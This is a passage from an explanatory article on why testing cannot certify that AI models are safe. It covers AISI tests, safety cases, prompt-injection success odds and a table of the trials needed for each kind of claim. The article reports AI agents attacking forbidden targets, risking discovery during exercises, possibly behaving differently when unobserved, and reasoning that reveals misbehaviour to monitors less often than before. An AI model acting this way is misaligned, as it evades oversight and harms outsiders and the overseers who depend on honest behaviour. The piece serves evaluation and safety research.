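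The events of 2026 mostly support this. Zero Energy is a clear lower bound, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there are weak evidence about what it could do with better tools. The record is more mixed for autonomous systems. AISI's tests detected serious misbehaviour and measured how much one added sentence reduced it, and developers can use both results. But AISI designed its September test after seeing the same behaviour in July, and it acknowledges that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

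Evaluators who spoke to NPR disagreed more about how much evidence tests still provide than about these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from tests about how models behave in other settings. He still considers the findings meaningful and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called test results among the best evidence the industry has. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam was more pessimistic, writing in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

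Trials alone cannot certify Mallen's claim, because a patient agent with a distant goal would try to look like an agent without one. But the July incidents fit his reading, since the agents took large risks of discovery for the sake of a single exercise, which a patient agent with a distant goal would not be expected to do.

### Proposals for better tests and safety cases

Some of the weaknesses are easy to correct. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic criticises tests that give a model one prompt and count refusals. According to Business Standard's summary, a model may refuse at first and then supply the same information after several follow-up questions, so testers should judge whole conversations and fail any that contain an inappropriate answer. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 20 answers would have a 33% chance of containing at least one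 harmful answer.

In one internal OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic also wants testers to define the behaviour before they begin and to use questions that were not in the model's training data. It cautions that AI judges can overlook harmful content, for instance when an answer also includes a warning. These improvements make the count more accurate and the test conditions more realistic, but they do not reduce the number of trials needed to support a claim about a very rare failure.

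A safety case can bring in other evidence. AISI defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In 2024 it published a template for one type, the inability argument, that a model cannot carry out a dangerous attack. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making safety cases a requirement. The Zero Energy results make it much harder to argue that OpenAI's own newest models are unable to hack. A safety case for those models would have to argue that they are not inclined to attack, or that filters, isolation and monitoring would stop them.

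Each of those steps needs its own support. The September comparison counts against the claim that GPT-6 Astra would not attack, at least when its instructions are vague. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that it does so less than before. Isolation depends on correct configuration, and a configuration error led to the breaches at three organisations. A good safety case would set out these dependencies so that reviewers could check them, but requiring a safety case would not supply the missing evidence.

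### What different claims would take

The table gives approximate numbers at 95% confidence. A short test before release can easily support only the claims about ability, comparison and average severity.

| Claim | Trials needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a particular network attack more often than not | 5 successes in 5 runs | The exercise has the same defences and starting position as the real target |
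| One model attacks forbidden targets more often than another, with true rates of 29% and 6% | About 45 independent runs of each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | The scenarios resemble use, and recognising the simulation does not affect the two models differently |
| Average severity of misbehaviour, scored from 0 to 4, is known to within 0.05 | About 11,800 tasks | The grader is accurate, the tasks match those in use, and no rare disaster is far worse than the scale allows |
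| Fewer than one 15-hour run in 1,000 includes an attack on outsiders | 3,000 clean runs, or about 46,000 machine-hours | The runs are independent, cover the range of real tasks, and a reviewer would notice every attack |
| Fewer than one coding task in 100,000 includes an action that is part of a misaligned plan | 300,000 clean tasks | The monitor catches every such action, and the model behaves the same in tests and in use |
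| Fewer than one task in a billion ends in a catastrophe | 3 billion clean tasks | As above, and the model and its conditions of use stay the same throughout |
| The model never exceeds its authorisation | No finite number, unless the possible situations are few and repeatable | A proof covering every situation, or a barrier that the model cannot bypass or alter |
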